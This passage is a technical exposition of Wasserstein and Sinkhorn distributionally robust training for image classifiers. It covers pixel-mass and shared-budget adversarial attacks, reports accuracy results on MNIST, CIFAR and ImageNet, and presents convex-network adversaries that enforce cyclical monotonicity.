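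They bound the gap between the lowest worst-case loss on n training examples and the lowest on the whole population. If the loss never exceeds β, the probability that the gap exceeds 2Dₙ + s in a given direction is at most exp(−2s²n/β²). With β = 1, n = 50,000 and s = 0.01, this is about 0.00005. Dₙ measures the complexity of the class of networks, and for a large network 2Dₙ may well be the larger term.

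### Why this does not stop pixel-mass attacks

Squared Euclidean distance compares images pixel by pixel, so it can rank changes in the opposite order from pixel-transport distance, as it does for the shifted and greyed rows in the first section.

The budgets also differ in size. An MNIST digit has a total mass of about 100, so a pixel-mass attacker with ε = 0.1 can move 10 units by one pixel. That is enough to empty ten white pixels and fill ten black ones next to them, an ℓ2 change of √20, or about 4.5. According to Sinha and colleagues, the average ℓ2 norm of a digit is 9.21. *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) kept its training perturbations to about 4% of the average norm, which is 0.37 for MNIST. The pixel-mass attack can therefore change an image by twelve times as much as the perturbations used in training.

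That paper has "Sinkhorn" in its title because it adds an entropy term to the transport between datasets. The term spreads each image's probability over a cloud of altered copies, from which the training program draws samples. Neither this training nor the ℓ2 attacks used to test it on MNIST involves moving brightness between pixels. Accuracy was higher than the baseline at every attack strength. A weak entropy term worked best against small perturbations and a stronger one against large ones, and the results were very sensitive to the term's strength.

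The framework of Sinha and colleagues would cover pixel-mass attacks if the cost c(z, x) were the pixel-transport distance W(x, z). But each gradient step of the search would then require solving a transport problem between two images, which adds up to 15 problems per training image in each epoch. The method would still avoid the projection, but not the large transport plans.

Using W(x, z) as the penalty would also lose the concavity guarantee. W(x, z) is the value of a linear program, so it is piecewise linear in z and has no curvature to cancel that of the loss, however large the penalty weight. An entropy term would add some curvature, but it would bring back the Sinkhorn iteration, and leaving an image unchanged would no longer give zero penalty.

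Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2026), in *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization*, do combine the two uses on paper. Their attacker has one budget for the dataset and a separate transport plan inside each image:

maximise the average of L(θ, vᵢ, yᵢ), subject to (1/N) Σᵢ ⟨Πᵢ, C⟩ ≤ ε,

where ⟨Πᵢ, C⟩ is the cost of the plan that turns image xᵢ into vᵢ. They describe direct optimisation over the plans as computationally demanding and add an entropy term to speed it up.

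However, the cost matrix in their equivalence proof assigns a cost of 2 to moving a unit to any other pixel, near or far, so the transport cost is the ℓ1 norm of the change. A matrix of pixel distances would give a genuine pixel-mass attack with a shared budget. Their experiments used synthetic data and MNIST, where their attack was stronger than the fast gradient sign method, especially at small budgets.

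### Attacks that share a budget across a test set

Norm-based distributional attacks take much less computation, and researchers have run them on large networks. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) generalises the fast gradient sign method and PGD so that some images can move further than others. Such attacks are awkward to use in training because the projection involves the whole dataset at once. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* avoids this by giving each batch its own budget.

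*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, first posted in October 2025 and since revised, treats finding adversarial images and dividing the budget as separate steps. For each correctly classified image, the attack picks the highest-scoring wrong labels, three on CIFAR-10, five on CIFAR-100 and ten on ImageNet. It then takes up to 16 steps towards each label. When a step crosses the decision boundary, the attack uses eight rounds of bisection to find a point just beyond it, and it keeps the nearest such point.

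A linear program then determines how much probability to move from each original to its candidate. With one candidate per image, the solution moves probability in order of the distance between original and candidate, shortest first, until the budget runs out. At most one image has its probability split between the two, which hardly matters in a test set of 10,000.

The tests used the ℓ∞ norm, with a radius of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy of one adversarially trained ResNet-18 per dataset. The last column is for the 2023 attack alone.

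| Dataset | No attack | Limit for each image | Shared, p = 2 | Shared, p = 1 | 2023 attack, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.6 | 58.5 | 25.2 | 12.9 | 46.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.5 | 29.9 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 14.5 |
| ImageNet | 52.9 | 26.8 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 15.3 |

Sharing the budget lowers accuracy a great deal, even though the average movement is no larger. Some images still change a lot, since sixteen steps of a quarter of the radius can move a CIFAR image by 32/255, an eighth of the brightness range, which a viewer would probably notice. The low accuracy therefore doesn't contradict the robustness these networks show when each image has its own limit.

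The improvement over the 2023 attack comes from both better candidate images and better weights. When the linear program used the 2023 attack's images at two budgets, refined by bisection, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with p = 2 was 31.4%. Across four older attacks, bisection alone lowered mean accuracy by 3 to 20 points under a shared budget.

All 18 networks in the study had their lowest accuracy under the new search at p = 2. For one of them, a large 2024 network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.7% on unaltered images to 42.6%. Attacking 5,000 ImageNet photographs took 10 minutes for the ResNet-18 on one H100 GPU and 48 minutes on average across the four ImageNet networks.

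*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* also proves that a worst-case loss can rank networks in the wrong order. With ten classes, a barely correct prediction can have a cross-entropy loss close to ln 10, about 2.3, while a narrowly wrong one can have a loss of just 0.69. A network that an attacker can fool on nearly every image may therefore have a lower worst-case loss than one the attacker cannot fool at all. The study found a pair of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the one that was more accurate under attack had the higher loss. Training that minimises the worst-case loss, as Sinha and colleagues' method does, may thus select the less robust of two networks.

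### Adversaries that waste no transport

The concavity condition is hard to meet in a deep network. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) point out that upper bounds on how fast AlexNet's output can change with its input reach about a million, and that bounds on its curvature are usually even harder to compute. A penalty on altering images that was high enough to guarantee concavity would keep them so close to the originals that training would be almost ordinary. At useful penalty levels, the separate searches can get stuck at poor local maxima.

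The September 2026 paper uses a property, cyclical monotonicity, that links the searches. A map from originals to altered images is cyclically monotone if no reshuffling of the altered images among the originals lowers the total squared distance. The best possible attack must have this property, because otherwise the attacker could reshuffle the same altered images to lower that distance while keeping the same loss.

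Separate gradient searches can violate it even with two points in a plane. In the paper's example, the original points are (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The searches end at (2.17, 1.98) and (−3.96, −2.00), respectively, for a total squared distance of 36.6. Swapping the end points reduces the total to 28.0.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues propose two remedies:

- **Multi-start particle ascent** pools the altered images of a batch. Each original takes the one that is best for it, after accounting for the cost of the move, and continues the gradient search from there. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the batch size.
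- **The convex-network adversary** trains a second network whose output is a convex function of the image, and uses the gradient of that function as the map. The gradient of a convex function is always cyclically monotone, so the adversary cannot waste transport in this way.

The classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked within an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5. The corruption column is an average over 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and weather effects, each at five strengths.

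| Training method | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | Corruptions | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 14.8 | 0.2 | 81.9 | – |
| PGD | 90.1 | 53.4 | 50.3 | 79.9 | 659 |
| Separate penalised searches | 90.1 | 52.4 | 48.9 | 79.2 | 1,320 |
| Sinkhorn, between datasets | 90.0 | 53.1 | 49.6 | 79.4 | 6,241 |
| Unrestricted network as adversary | 89.5 | 50.3 | 44.3 | 77.3 | 11,051 |
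| Multi-start particle ascent | 91.4 | 55.3 | 54.5 | 83.2 | 3,612 |
| Convex-network adversary | 91.4 | 58.1 | 57.7 | 82.8 | 4,037 |

Training with the convex-network adversary scored 7.5 points higher than PGD training under AutoAttack but took six times as long. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs in the same ten classes, it reached 82.6% accuracy, higher than the other robust methods but below the 87.1% of ordinary training.

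Wasted transport does not explain all the differences. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured it as the average squared distance beyond the minimum, and found 0.0000001 for the convex-network adversary, 0.0008 for the separate searches and 0.0014 for the Sinkhorn method. Yet the Sinkhorn method was slightly more robust than the separate searches. The reshuffling argument also applies directly only to images with the same label, because assigning a cat's altered image to a dog's original can change the loss.
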